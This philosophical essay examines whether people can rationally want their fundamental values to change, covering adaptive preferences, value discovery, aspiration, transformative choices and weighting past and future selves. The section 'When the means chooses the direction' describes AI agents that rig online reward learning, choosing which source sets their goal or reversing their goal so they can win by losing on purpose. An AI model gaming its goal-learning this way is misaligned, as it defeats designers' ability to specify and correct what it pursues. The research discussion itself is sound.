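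The second reply seems correct. MacIntosh supports it with the example of life insurance. People buy it because they want their families to be provided for after they die, although they won't be there to enjoy it. They want something to happen, whether or not they will be pleased when it does. In the same way, Gandhi wants people to stay alive, and he wouldn't get what he wants by ceasing to mind when they die.

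The questioner thought some changes were harmless, such as coming to like another vegetable instead of carrots, if the two were alike in every important way except taste. This suggests a difference between tastes and many fundamental values. Most people value carrots largely for their taste, so someone whose taste changes can enjoy the other vegetable instead and need not lose anything they care about. But Gandhi cares about other people, and their deaths would be just as bad for them after he had taken the pill.

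A consistent person can still want a fundamental value to change. Suppose the pill wears off overnight, and a tyrant will spare 1,000 prisoners if Gandhi takes it and spends that night locked in an empty cell. If Gandhi cared only about saving lives, he should take it, because nobody would die as a result and 1,000 people would live. If he also cared about never being someone who is willing to kill, he would have to decide which mattered more to him.

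MacIntosh notes that people who want above all to keep a certain preference never gain by changing it. Some people probably feel this way about their deepest values, which would explain why they refuse to change them even when refusing means giving up a lot. This makes beneficial changes in fundamental values rarer than beneficial changes in taste, but not contradictory.

### Approval before and after a change

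The question about the puppies treats later approval as if it could stand in for approval now. One reason to doubt this is that later approval is so easy to get. The proof of the inequality works for any values, so we can also apply it to the ones a person ends up with:

v(a(v)) ≥ v(a(u))

Acting on the new values v is always at least as good, judged by v, as acting on the old values u. An agent that has come to value fish at 10 and meat at 6 will think it gained 4 by switching from meat to fish, though by its old values it would have expected to lose 4. If the pill turned Gandhi into a killer, he would probably be glad afterwards, and so would a killer whom another pill turned into a pacifist. Since people would approve of almost any such change afterwards, we can learn very little from their approval about whether the change was good.

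In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke imagines an extreme case, a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives them very strong preferences for whatever happens to be the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the person will strongly prefer that it did. If the person has a preference against such interference, the machine can remove that first. Many people would refuse to go into the machine, even though everyone who has been through it would presumably approve of the result.

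A person can also approve of a change beforehand and dislike its results. In one of MacIntosh's cases, you want as many of my marbles as possible, and I will give you five, but only if you come to hate marbles. By your present preferences, five marbles are better than none, so you should change. Afterwards I force the marbles on you, and you wish you had none. MacIntosh accepts this result and holds that a rational person chooses by the preferences they have when choosing. If you already care how your later self will feel, you can count that against the deal, because that concern is one of your present preferences.

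The fable of the fox and the grapes shows why the order matters. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), he considers a utilitarian who sees no harm in keeping the fox away from the grapes because the fox doesn't want them anyway. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only *because* he is convinced he can't have them, so it is hard to use his preference to justify keeping them from him.

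Not every adaptive preference is a mistake, however. The fox is wrong about the grapes if he believes that ripe ones are sour, but he need not be wrong about anything if his tastes have changed so that ripe grapes no longer appeal to him. Defenders of adaptive preferences argue that many of them are fully rational, and propose to distinguish good ones from bad ones by asking whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection.

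In an example of Zinke's, Ann is a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star, and her parents might reasonably encourage her to take up painting. Suppose that at 25 she loves painting and no longer cares about singing. If she approves of the change only because she now loves painting, her approval counts for no more than that of someone who has been through Zinke's machine. But she may also have cared all along about making things that other people enjoy. If she judges the change by that value and still approves, her approval counts for more, because the change didn't produce that value.

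Even so, this doesn't show that Ann endorsed the change when she was 15. She would have had to consider it while she still longed to sing, count the loss of that longing against it, and approve anyway. She may well have refused. The test of reflection also needs limits, because a person might endorse circular preferences even after reflecting, and nobody could know everything relevant about the lives they didn't lead.

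### Wanting only the effects

Arguably, none of these people really want different values. The sleepy woman wants to be alert, the tennis player wants to win, and anyone who signs the billionaire's contract wants a million dollars. They would gladly keep their current values if they could get these things without changing.

MacIntosh discusses a related objection to the idea that usefulness is a reason for preferring something. If *preferring* to drink the toxin would be useful, that seems to be a reason to prefer to prefer it, but not a reason to prefer drinking it. MacIntosh answers that in these unusual situations the value of a thing can't always be separated from the value of preferring it. If the two can be separated, people can use conditioning or another indirect method to acquire the preference, as long as they gain more than they lose by doing so.

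The first answer is not very convincing, because the toxin is just as unpleasant however much someone pays for the intention to drink it. But if the objection succeeds, it counts against the conflict view, because a person can then prefer not drinking to drinking and want the opposite preference, without being mistaken about either or having conflicting preferences.

A person who wants something only for its effects still wants it. Hardly anyone wants a hip replacement for its own sake, but people who need one join the waiting list and sign the consent form. Similarly, the person facing the scanner wants a real intention because the billionaire won't pay for a fake one. The objection does show that this person's wish is derived and would disappear if the billionaire withdrew the offer. Defenders of the conflict view could accept this and limit their claim to people who want a new value for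 its own sake. They would then have to give up the claim that wanting one's values to change *always* shows a conflict, and they would need to know why a person wants to change before concluding whether the wish shows one.

This applies even to the respondent's example of people who wish they could eat less. Suppose a second helping would make someone worse off by 2 units because it harms their health, and skipping it would make them worse off by 3 because they would be hungry. They eat it, which is the right choice by their own preferences. With a smaller appetite, they could skip it without going hungry, so they would be better off by 2. They have competing desires but only one ranking of what to do, and that ranking gives them a good reason to wish for a smaller appetite.

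## Approving of how values change without choosing the result

The LessWrong commenter argued that anyone who wholeheartedly preferred more fish would already be eating it, and also pointed out that "way" can mean either a direction or a means. Together, these remarks suggest how Christiano and the respondent could both be partly right. According to the commenter, nobody can consistently want their values to change toward eating more fish. But people can want their values to change by certain means, for instance by coming to prefer whatever foods good nutritional studies recommend in future. Such people can't name anything wrong with their present diet, but they know how new information might improve it.

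### A study with an unknown result

Suppose someone has to choose between diets A and B and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that A is healthier. Picking the healthier diet is worth 10 to them and picking the other is worth nothing. If they choose now, they will choose A, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they first read a fully reliable study, they will pick the healthier diet, whichever it is, so the choice will be worth 10. They should be willing to give up anything less than 4 to see the study.

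They don't know which diet they will prefer afterwards. With probability 0.6 the study will make them certain that A is healthier, and with probability 0.4 it will make them certain that it isn't. The probability they expect to give A later is therefore, on average,

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

which is what they give it now. They welcome the study without favouring either result. This is also the sound part of the argument about fish, because someone who expected the study to move them towards B on average should already have moved.

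The same is true of less reliable studies. If the study gets the answer right 80 per cent of the time, following it is worth 8. A result in favour of A raises the probability of A to about 0.86, and a result in favour of B lowers it to about 0.27. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 0.6. A study that is right only 60 per cent of the time doesn't help this person, who can do as well by guessing A.

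London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The person choosing a diet needs only one fundamental preference, for being healthy, to want the study, and no part of them has to favor B already.

The commenter held that values can be improved only if they are derived, or if they are fundamental but inconsistent with one another.

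### When the means chooses the direction

Someone who approves of a way of changing their values is neutral about the result only if they can't steer it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for AI systems that learn their goals while pursuing them. Their main example is a child who will decide between banking and medicine by asking one parent. Banking goals are easier to satisfy, so the child gets a reward of 10 if it ends up wanting to be a banker and 1 if a doctor.

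If the parents agree and the child just doesn't know what they think, it will get the same answer from either. But suppose the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. Then it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and if it wants the larger reward, it will ask its mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this riggable. Adults do much the same when they decide to follow a friend's advice about whether to leave their job, then ask a friend who has just left theirs and will probably tell them to leave.

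Even a process that leaves the average unchanged can be open to manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white and want white to win, or play as black and want black to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its future goal so that it will want its opponent to win. The probability that it will want white to win is 1/2 either way, so the process passes the same test as the diet study. Yet the agent has a good reason to reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

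The diet study is trustworthy because its result depends on which diet is healthier and not on anything the reader does. If values can change in a similarly trustworthy way, there must be something for the change to depend on.

### Finding out what one values

Fundamental preferences don't rest on beliefs about what will achieve something else, so it is unclear what a study could correct. Not knowing how one's values will change is not in itself a reason to approve of the change. Suppose the agent that values meat at 10 and fish at 6 holds both preferences as fundamental. Some process has a 50 per cent chance of swapping them and otherwise leaves them alone. By the agent's present values, going through it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 and refusing is worth 10, so the agent should refuse, however much thought the process involves.

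It might not refuse if it were unsure whether 10 and 6 were the right figures. People often talk as though they could be mistaken about their own values. They may say, for example, that they thought they wanted a quiet life but then found it dull. On one account that LessWrong users have debated, people really can be mistaken in this way, because they have beliefs about what they value, and feelings such as pleasure and disgust are evidence for or against those beliefs.

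Feelings can also be misleading evidence. Someone enjoys an unfamiliar dish, then feels disgusted on learning that it is made of ant larvae. On reflection, they attribute the disgust to an inborn aversion to having insects in their mouth, so they treat it as weak evidence about how much they value the dish, just as wet pavement is weak evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler was on.

If this is right, the diet calculation applies here too. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to caring more about music than about medicine can welcome a year of trying both without hoping for either result.

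The account fits some cases well. One man believed for years that he liked bare modern buildings. When he compared examples of bare and ornamented buildings, he realised that he preferred ornament and had loved the buildings at Disney World since childhood. He thought he had been misled by identifying with characters who live in modern houses, such as Bond villains. "Discovery" seems the right word because he had reacted more favourably to ornament all along. He had one preference about buildings and a false belief about it, rather than conflicting preferences.

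Other cases fit less well. A critic objected that people who try something and are disappointed have learned about the thing, not about their values. The critic added that a teenager who later gives up a grand theory of the purpose of life has simply changed, as wine changes in a barrel. A defender replied that values resemble a computer-generated apple on a television screen. No real apple exists, but viewers can still learn about the one on the screen and predict what it will look like in a minute.

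Another reader saw a difficulty with this reply. If half the screen turns blue, nothing determines whether the picture has failed or the apple has turned blue. In the same way, someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while ill could say that illness distorts the evidence, or that they value singing only when they are well. If both descriptions fit everything the person feels, then choosing one partly decides what they will "discover", rather like the child choosing which parent to ask.

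Cases of discovery also can't show that people approve of changes in their fundamental preferences, because if the man liked ornament all along, none of his fundamental preferences changed.

### Filling in values that are incomplete

Some of the values people come to hold don't seem to have been there all along. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may conclude that only a strong police force can keep violence down. If either could have happened, it is hard to believe that the adult's opinion was already in the child. The child's values were probably incomplete, and later thought and experience filled them in.

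London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this kind of reflection. Their agent starts with a coarse option and, by thinking, comes to distinguish two ways of carrying it out. Suppose someone values telling a friend an unwelcome truth at 5. They expect that, after some thought, one way of telling it will seem worth 8 and the other 2, but they have no idea which. If they acted now, they would be equally likely to tell it either way, for an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. After thinking, they can pick the way worth 8, a gain of 3, even though they didn't expect to prefer either way in particular.

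In general, if u₁ and u₂ are the values that the two ways will have after reflection, and q is the probability that the agent would act in the first way, then

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

where E stands for the average over everything the agent thinks reflection might reveal. The larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them, and is above it whenever they differ. London and Mohseni assume that the agent thinks the two might differ, and that its present valuation of the option equals the average of its expected later valuations. When reflection has a cost, the agent should go on for as long as the next round is expected to gain more than it costs. If successive rounds bring 3, 1 and 0.4 and each costs 0.5, it should stop after two.

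The assumption about later valuations matters because the calculation uses the later values to measure the gain of 3. If a hypnotist were to assign 8 to one way and 2 to the other at random, the calculation would give the same gain, but few people would think the hypnotist had helped them. The calculation is convincing only if the person already accepts the later values as a more exact version of their own. London and Mohseni say that their results concern commitments that an agent already endorses and makes more precise, not experiences that transform its preferences.

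It can be hard to tell whether a process makes values more exact or replaces them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Someone with no settled view of the treatment could come to favor or oppose it depending on the wording. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a gradual shift in someone's moral preferences can be legitimate if it comes from the person working out what they prefer, but that one has to know the mechanism behind the shift to call it legitimate.

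Incomplete values are still a problem for the conflict view. Someone who doesn't rank two options has no opposed preferences about them, but can want to think until they have a ranking.

The commenter's other category, people whose fundamental values are inconsistent, gives the conflict view more support because these people are already in conflict. But they don't have to want either side to win. Suppose telling a friend the truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and keeping quiet scores 2 and 7. London and Mohseni show that reflection can sometimes dissolve such a dilemma without weighing honesty against kindness. If telling the truth in private, with an offer of help, scores 8 for both, it is at least as good as every alternative on both values. If reflection reveals no such option, the person still has to choose.

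### Caring about the process for its own sake

Christiano would let his values change through his own long reflection, but he wouldn't let an antagonist change them. He may simply think he is less likely than an antagonist to make mistakes, but he may also care about shaping his values himself.

Suppose the agent that values meat at 10 and fish at 6 also puts a value of 5 on shaping its preferences through its own long thought. If thinking has a 50 per cent chance of swapping the values of meat and fish, it is worth 8 + 5 = 13 to the agent, compared with 10 for refusing to think. The agent would still rather keep its present values, since thinking is worth 10 + 5 = 15 if they stay the same and 6 + 5 = 11 if they swap. But even 11 is better than 10, so the agent approves of the process whichever result it brings. As with the prize for coming to prefer fish, an added benefit outweighs the loss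 from the swap, but here the benefit comes from the thinking itself rather than from someone else.

People plausibly have preferences of this kind. According to research on procedural justice cited in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), people care whether a process is fair as well as what it produces, and are more willing to comply with one they consider fair. This research is about institutions, however, and people may not feel the same way about their own minds.

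People also tend to approve of a process because they like its result. One participant quoted in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) said of a proposal put to a vote, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy." Anyone who claims to trust long thought can check whether they do the same. If they would accept a conclusion in favour of meat but blame exhaustion for one in favour of fish, they care about the result and not the process.

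### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ammann, who has written a series of posts on AI and changing human values, proposes a standard for judging how values change. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* defines value change as illegitimate when something removes or significantly reduces a person's ability to determine the process for themselves and correct its course. The standard does not assess whether the resulting values are good, a question Ammann finds confusing because the change also alters the values one would use to answer it.

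Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he enjoys it. He can stop whenever he likes. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommendation algorithm keeps offering them. All three end up with the same taste, but Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't. Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but such algorithms can encourage compulsive viewing and make it harder to stop and reconsider.

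Ammann describes this as a starting point, and readers soon found difficult cases. One reader compared some changes to crossing a rope bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might knowingly agree to a change they can't interrupt, and be glad of it both before and after. The change would then be acceptable to them without being legitimate in Ammann's sense. Ammann acknowledged that the example was strong, but was wary of giving up the standard in favour of what an idealised future self would supposedly accept.

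The ability to stop is also limited protection, because the process may remove the wish to stop. After a year, Elsa might be free to leave at any time and have no desire to. Her change would count as illegitimate only if the standard requires that she can still seriously consider leaving, which is harder to check than whether anything prevents her from leaving.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) argue in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that conversations with AI systems can change people's values without their noticing, and can alienate them from their own identity. They were answering Aboodi (2025), who argued that such shifts are a problem only when they result from manipulation. Ammann's standard supports Buijsman and colleagues, since people can't correct a change they are unaware of. But the standard may be too strict, because people absorb the values of a new workplace or group of friends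 all the time, mostly without noticing, and few would call this illegitimate.

### Is the standard itself a fixed value?

A reader of Ammann's series rejected its starting point, arguing that our real fundamental values are the ones we don't want to change. If we are happy for our views about how to organise society to change over time, those views were never fundamental. The fundamental value is a higher one about *how* such views should change, and we should want it to stay exactly as it is. By this argument, Christiano's approval of long thought is fixed, and everything he lets it revise is a derived value.

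The objection counts only against the more ambitious form of the endorsement view, which says that people can approve of changes in their fundamental values. It doesn't support the conflict view, because someone with one fixed standard and many derived values can want the derived values to change without having conflicting preferences.

It also seems wrong about what "derived" means. A man may be willing to let long thought revise his love of jazz, but he doesn't love jazz *because* he approves of long thought, so the love isn't derived from the approval. If he stopped trusting long thought, he would presumably still love jazz. A value can govern when another may change without being the reason for holding that other value, just as the rules for amending a constitution are not the reason people want free elections.

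Ammann makes a related point. If I like having a certain yellow box because I believe it contains chocolates, I will lose interest in it when I find it empty, and my liking for chocolate explains why. But we could explain that liking by a desire for tasty food, and that desire by a desire for pleasure. We can always postulate a deeper value that never changed, but if it fits every possible change, we can't use it to predict which one will happen. For example, knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't tell us whether he will take up poetry or jazz.

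The standard doesn't have to be permanent either. Someone who trusts solitary thought might think alone for a month, conclude that people reason better in company, and trust discussion from then on. They would have used solitary thought to approve its replacement. Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* examines the same puzzle in law. Suppose a constitution says that an amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of the legislature vote for it, and the legislature uses this clause to replace it with one that requires three quarters. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that no clause could authorise this without paradox, since the new rule contradicts the one that makes it valid. Suber disagrees and observes that countries have changed their amending clauses.

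A common answer to Ross is that the two rules apply at different times, and the same answer works for preferences. Asymmetry rules out opposite rankings at the same moment, but someone can rank solitary thought above discussion in March and below it in April. People do need some standard now to approve of anything, but this doesn't mean the standard must be permanent.

### Brainwashing, persuasion, therapy and long thought

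Brainwashing meets almost none of the conditions for legitimate value change. The cult picks the direction, Elsa can't easily interrupt the process, and the result doesn't depend on anything about jazz. Even so, someone might accept a bad means for the sake of the direction. Ammann mentions a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, and concedes that, by the standard of legitimacy, no one should press it unless people could back out. Someone who would gladly use such a button on themselves alone wants peacefulness enough to accept that way of getting it.

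With persuasion, much depends on how the speaker chose what to say. The person who thinks diet A is healthier with probability 0.6 might meet a salesman who mentions only the studies that favour B. If they know he would have found such a study whichever diet was healthier, hearing about one shouldn't change their view much. If they don't know this, they may end up preferring B, although everything he told them was true and they could have walked away at any point. This change looks legitimate by Ammann's standard, even though the salesman chose the evidence to produce it.

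Good persuasion seems to work through good reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that it is hard to use models of people as bundles of preferences to distinguish genuine progress from arbitrary change, because these models usually leave out the details that would justify one change and not another. For example, a customer persuaded by a salesman and a reader persuaded by an honest review may end up ranking their options identically, even though they changed their minds for different reasons.

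People usually go to therapy wanting a particular change, such as to be less afraid or to stop drinking, and many of them are in conflict when they arrive. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and health services deliberately shape preferences, and that society accepts this in the treatment of addiction because it regards the addict's preferences as distorted. Calling them distorted implies a view of how they should change, so society is approving of the result as well as the method. Someone who sees a therapist to find out what they want from life, with no answer in mind, is closer to the reader of the diet study.

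An antidepressant changes what people care about without giving them any reasons, yet many who choose to take one approve of the effect. If the same pill unexpectedly made someone psychotic, they would have consented to taking it but not to anything like the result. So people can welcome a change that bypasses their reasoning, and agreeing to a procedure does not mean they will welcome the change it produces.

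Long thought is the most favourable case for the endorsement view, but even here few people would accept just any result. If Gandhi reflected for ten years and decided to become a murderer, most of his admirers would conclude that something had gone wrong with the reflection, and so would Gandhi if asked beforehand. Suppose a person assigns a value of 5 to shaping their own preferences through long thought, and counts becoming willing to kill as a loss of 1,000. If that is the only bad result they fear, they should start thinking only if its probability is below 0.5 per cent. Anyone who approves of long thought as readily as Christiano does is probably confident that the risk is lower. Their approval of the process then depends partly on a belief about where it will lead, though the calculation still requires only one consistent set of preferences.

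## Wanting values one does not yet understand

Someone signs up for a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. Most of it bores her, but a few pieces have moved her a little, and she suspects she is missing something. Unlike the reader waiting for a diet study, who trusts a process without knowing its result, she has already picked the direction in which she wants to change. But she can't say exactly what is good about the music, because she would have to love it to know. People who decide to become parents are in a similar position. They hope to love a child they have never met, and may have little idea what that will be like.

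A student who takes a class because she wants to love music is hard to explain both on the view that her wish shows she already ranks music highly and on the view that she approves of the change by her present values. On the first view, she wouldn't need the class. On the second, it is hard to see which of her present values she is using, since she does not yet love music.

### Callard's paradox of self-creation

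Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls the student's project aspiration, which means working to acquire a value that one only partly grasps. She starts from a paradox adapted from Galen Strawson. Suppose a person who values E comes to value M. If M follows from E, perhaps as a means to it, the person has only worked out what their old values implied. If M doesn't follow from E, their old values don't explain why they adopted it, so the change came from luck or outside influence rather than from them. Either way, it seems that people can't give themselves new values.

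Callard's solution is to separate two requirements. Reasons must connect the old self to the new one, and the new self must have a value that doesn't depend on the old self's values. These conflict only if the old self must set the standard, and Callard thinks the new self sets it. The student treats the music lover she hopes to become as the standard, and her own efforts as imperfect attempts to meet it.

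Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", or anticipatory. Part of such a reason appeals to the person she is now, such as the chocolate bar she has promised herself for sitting through an opera. The other part is the value of the music, which she will fully grasp only if she becomes a music lover. Pinching yourself to stay awake during a symphony normally shows that you don't appreciate it. The student's pinching counts as a response to the music only because she hopes that one day she will listen without it.

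Callard claims that the student's future self sets the standard for judging how well she is doing, not that the future causes the past. The student goes to class because of her present, partial grasp of music.

Aspiring to a value differs from filling in the details of a vague aim. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may not have decided between a party and a film, but they know why they are finishing their work early. A student who takes a music class hoping to come to love music can't fully explain why she bought a bus pass to get there, because she doesn't yet understand what she hopes to value. She also can't reliably judge her own progress, so she depends on teachers and friends who already love music.

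Almost anyone will approve of their values once they have them, which is a difficulty for Callard. Elsa, whose cult taught her to love jazz, might have begun with a slight interest and looked up to the person she was becoming, as Callard's aspirants do. If the later self sets the standard, Elsa did well. Callard can reply that aspirants try to appreciate things for the value they really have, but this reply depends on whether some things are worth valuing whatever anyone thinks of them.

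### Why wanting to want is not enough

A simpler description of the student is that she wants to want to listen to music. Callard argues that second-order desires and other forms of self-approval can't explain how people acquire values, because people have to judge by the values they already have.

Suppose someone has only three values, V1, V2 and V3. If they ask whether V1 is worth having, V1 will influence the answer. They could instead ask whether a person with only V2 and V3 should adopt V1, but they are not that person, so the answer doesn't settle what they should do. Or they could check whether their values fit together. A feminist who did this might conclude that she ought to care about some form of political activism that doesn't move her. She would then believe she should value it, but she wouldn't value it yet.

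She could go on to act on that judgement. Callard calls this self-cultivation. Her example is someone who joins a gym for their health and expects to start liking exercise. Like the sleepy woman who wished she liked Mountain Dew, this person already understands the benefit they are after. The same was true of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and eventually left Wall Street for clown school. He had to resist a lot of social pressure, but he hardly had to learn what he wanted.

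Callard's argument shows that a second-order desire doesn't produce a new value or fully justify it, but leaves open whether aspirants have such desires. The student presumably does want to want to listen. In a footnote, Frankfurt describes someone who wants to be moved by whatever moves a person he admires, without knowing what that is, which is quite close to aspiration.

### Is an aspirant in conflict?

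Callard thinks that an aspirant, someone trying to acquire values she does not yet fully understand, is in "intrinsic conflict" between the outlook she is trying to acquire and the one she is trying to leave. She can't disown her old outlook the way an unwilling addict disowns his craving, because she still largely lives by it. She also can't fully side with the new one, because she only partly understands it.

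This conflict is sharpest when people value their current outlook. Some see their indifference to music as part of being unpretentious. Others, who call themselves child-free by choice, value the freedom to work and travel. If they start trying to love music or to want children, they risk giving up something they know to be good for something that may not be. These people fit the conflict view well, although they can be aware of both sides of the conflict.

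But Callard also says that sometimes a person leaves behind only a failure to appreciate something. A student who finds symphonies dull needn't be attached to finding them dull. On the evening of her music class she may be tempted to stay in and watch television, but if she thinks going is better and goes, she has competing desires but a single ranking of the two options. So aspiring doesn't require conflicting preferences, though aspirants often have them.

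### Can people doubt their values?

In the Minds Almost Meeting conversation, Callard says that to value something is to be disposed to believe that it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings about it, such as a sense of loss when it is gone. She believes square dancing is valuable and is glad it exists, but she doesn't value it herself because she has no interest in doing it. She says that to doubt something is to ask whether it is true. People can therefore doubt the belief that is part of a value, but not the desires or the feelings.

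She concludes that people change their values by adding to them. They come to care more about something they already cared about a little, and less about other things. As a teenager she collected books, but she stopped caring about them as objects when she realised she valued them for their ideas.

Hanson thought that adding and subtracting values were two ways of describing a change in their weights. He came to care less about conventional status after he met people who had it and seemed to get less out of it than he would have hoped, and after he found things he liked better. He listed further ways of changing one's values, such as spending time with people who have different ones or looking for inconsistencies in one's own choices. Callard replied that many such methods only cause a change, much as a pill might remove a belief without the person doubting it. Hanson didn't see why this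 mattered if the method worked.

Hanson seems right that people can use all these methods deliberately, and his loss of interest in status looks at least partly like subtraction. Callard's argument about consistency is stronger than his. Someone who has always cared only slightly about music may have consistent values, so checking them for consistency won't lead to caring more.

Callard's account of valuing also explains why the music student, who expects to value music more in a year, doesn't already value it more. Someone who expects a study to raise their confidence in diet B should raise it already. The student can likewise change her beliefs now, by trusting her teacher that the music is worth loving. But this conviction doesn't by itself make her enjoy the music. Callard notes that judging that you ought to feel something doesn't even tend to make you feel it.

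### Experiences one cannot assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess in advance. *Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) sets out and criticises this argument. Paul uses the example of Mary, a character in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who has spent her whole life in a black and white room and can't know what seeing red is like until she sees it. Paul thinks that people who have never had a child are in the same position about having one. If they don't know what it would be like for them, they can't give it a value or calculate its expected utility. The experience may also change their preferences, so they have to decide which preferences to use. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to *discover* what it is like to be a parent.

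The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already raised the problem of changing preferences. In *Big Decisions* (2017, first published in 2006), she compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates her idea of a small decision with a shopper choosing between identical boxes of corn flakes, who just picks one because it would make no sense to deliberate. Big decisions change the beliefs and desires that a person reasons from. Ullmann-Margalit described a man who didn't want to become the "boring type" who has children. He had children, became boring as he had feared, and was happy, so his new preferences supported a choice that his old ones had counted against. She thought that someone facing such a decision could only make a leap of faith.

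Chang doubts that either argument shows a breakdown of rational choice. People who have never had children can ask parents who resemble them, and they have had many of the feelings involved before, if not in that combination. Chang's main example is Mike May, who had an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. Suppose that beforehand he gave seeing a 50 per cent chance of being thrilling, a 35 per cent chance of being confusing and depressing, a 10 per cent chance of being frightening, and a 5 per cent chance of being nothing special. If he values these at 10, −4, −6 and 0, the expected value is

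0.5 × 10 + 0.35 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−6) + 0.05 × 0 = 3

Chang also points out that people don't have children mainly for the experience. They want to bring a person into the world and into their lives, and they can value that without knowing how it will feel.

These are good replies to the claim that people can't assign any value at all, but they don't settle which preferences people should use to assign it. Chang thinks standard decision theory can give much the same answer as MacIntosh, that people should use their present preferences, informed by what they know about their future ones. That answer may not help everyone. McCoy and Ullman, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to decide by. Someone with no preferences about parenthood can't have conflicting ones, even if the decision feels agonising.

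### Judging a change by earlier or later preferences

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows why it is hard to choose between earlier and later preferences, using the example of a struggling artist who might become a successful banker with a banker's preferences. He distinguishes limited from extended preferences. A person's limited preferences compare situations in which their preferences stay the same. Their extended preferences also compare having one set of preferences with having another. Two food lovers might rank every dish identically, while only one of them would gladly give up the taste for fine food to gain one for music.

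For each set of extended preferences, Voorhoeve gives the best possible outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. The artist gives his present life 0.8. This means he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of his best outcome, being a successful artist, and a 20 per cent chance of his worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences. He gives only 0.3 to life as a successful banker who likes banking, but he would give that same life a 1 if he became that banker.

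If we judge each life by the preferences the artist would have while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. But this ignores how much he cares, as an artist, about remaining someone who loves art. If we judge both lives by the preferences he has as an artist, his welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.3. By that standard, however, we would later benefit the contented banker by turning him back into an artist, even if he hated the idea.

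A compromise keeps some of both problems. Suppose he was an artist for thirty years and then a banker for ten, and we average his preferences, weighting each by how long he has held it. Evening classes in art appreciation might then count as good for him even though he sees no point in them. Voorhoeve, who wants a standard of welfare that a whole society could use, suggests relying instead on a list of things that people with different values recognise as good, such as health, leisure and job satisfaction.

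Neither the artist nor the banker need have conflicting preferences at any one time. The conflict is between each person's preferences at two periods of life. Unlike the music student, the artist doesn't look up to the person he might become.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers a person deciding whether to adopt a child. They have close friends, help run an evening club for disabled adults, and prefer this life to a parent's. But they know that if they adopted, they would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. Asking which preferences they would prefer to have doesn't settle the matter, because they now prefer their current ones but would probably prefer a parent's after adopting.

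Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of successive selves. The present self decides on the group's behalf, using a weighted average of the values that past, present and future selves give each outcome.

Suppose the present self values staying child-free at 7 and adopting at 4, and the self who had become a parent would value having adopted at 9. Let w be the weight of the present self and 1 − w the weight of the future one. The value of adopting is then

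4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Staying child-free is worth 7 whatever the weights are, assuming that the person's values would stay the same if they didn't adopt. So they should adopt if the present self's weight, w, is less than 0.4. For example, adopting is worth 7.5 if w is 0.3, but only 6.5 if the two selves have equal weights.

Giving weight to a past self can also change the outcome. Suppose that at twenty this person longed for children and valued adopting at 9 and staying child-free at 2. Give that self a weight of 0.2 and the present and future selves 0.4 each. Adopting is now worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 7, and staying child-free is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6. The present and future selves still count equally, but the person should now adopt.

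In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew argues that we owe our future selves some weight because our decisions affect them, and may owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for us. He accepts that this doesn't tell us exactly how much weight to give them. The person in the example could therefore rationally adopt or not. The result also depends on whether different selves' numbers measure the same thing. If the parent's 9 were equivalent to a 6 on the present self's scale, no weighting would make adopting the better choice in the two-self example.

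Giving weight to future selves also doesn't show that every way of producing them is acceptable. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. The parent comes to love the child and is glad about what the government did, but the pressure still seems incompatible with the parent's autonomy.

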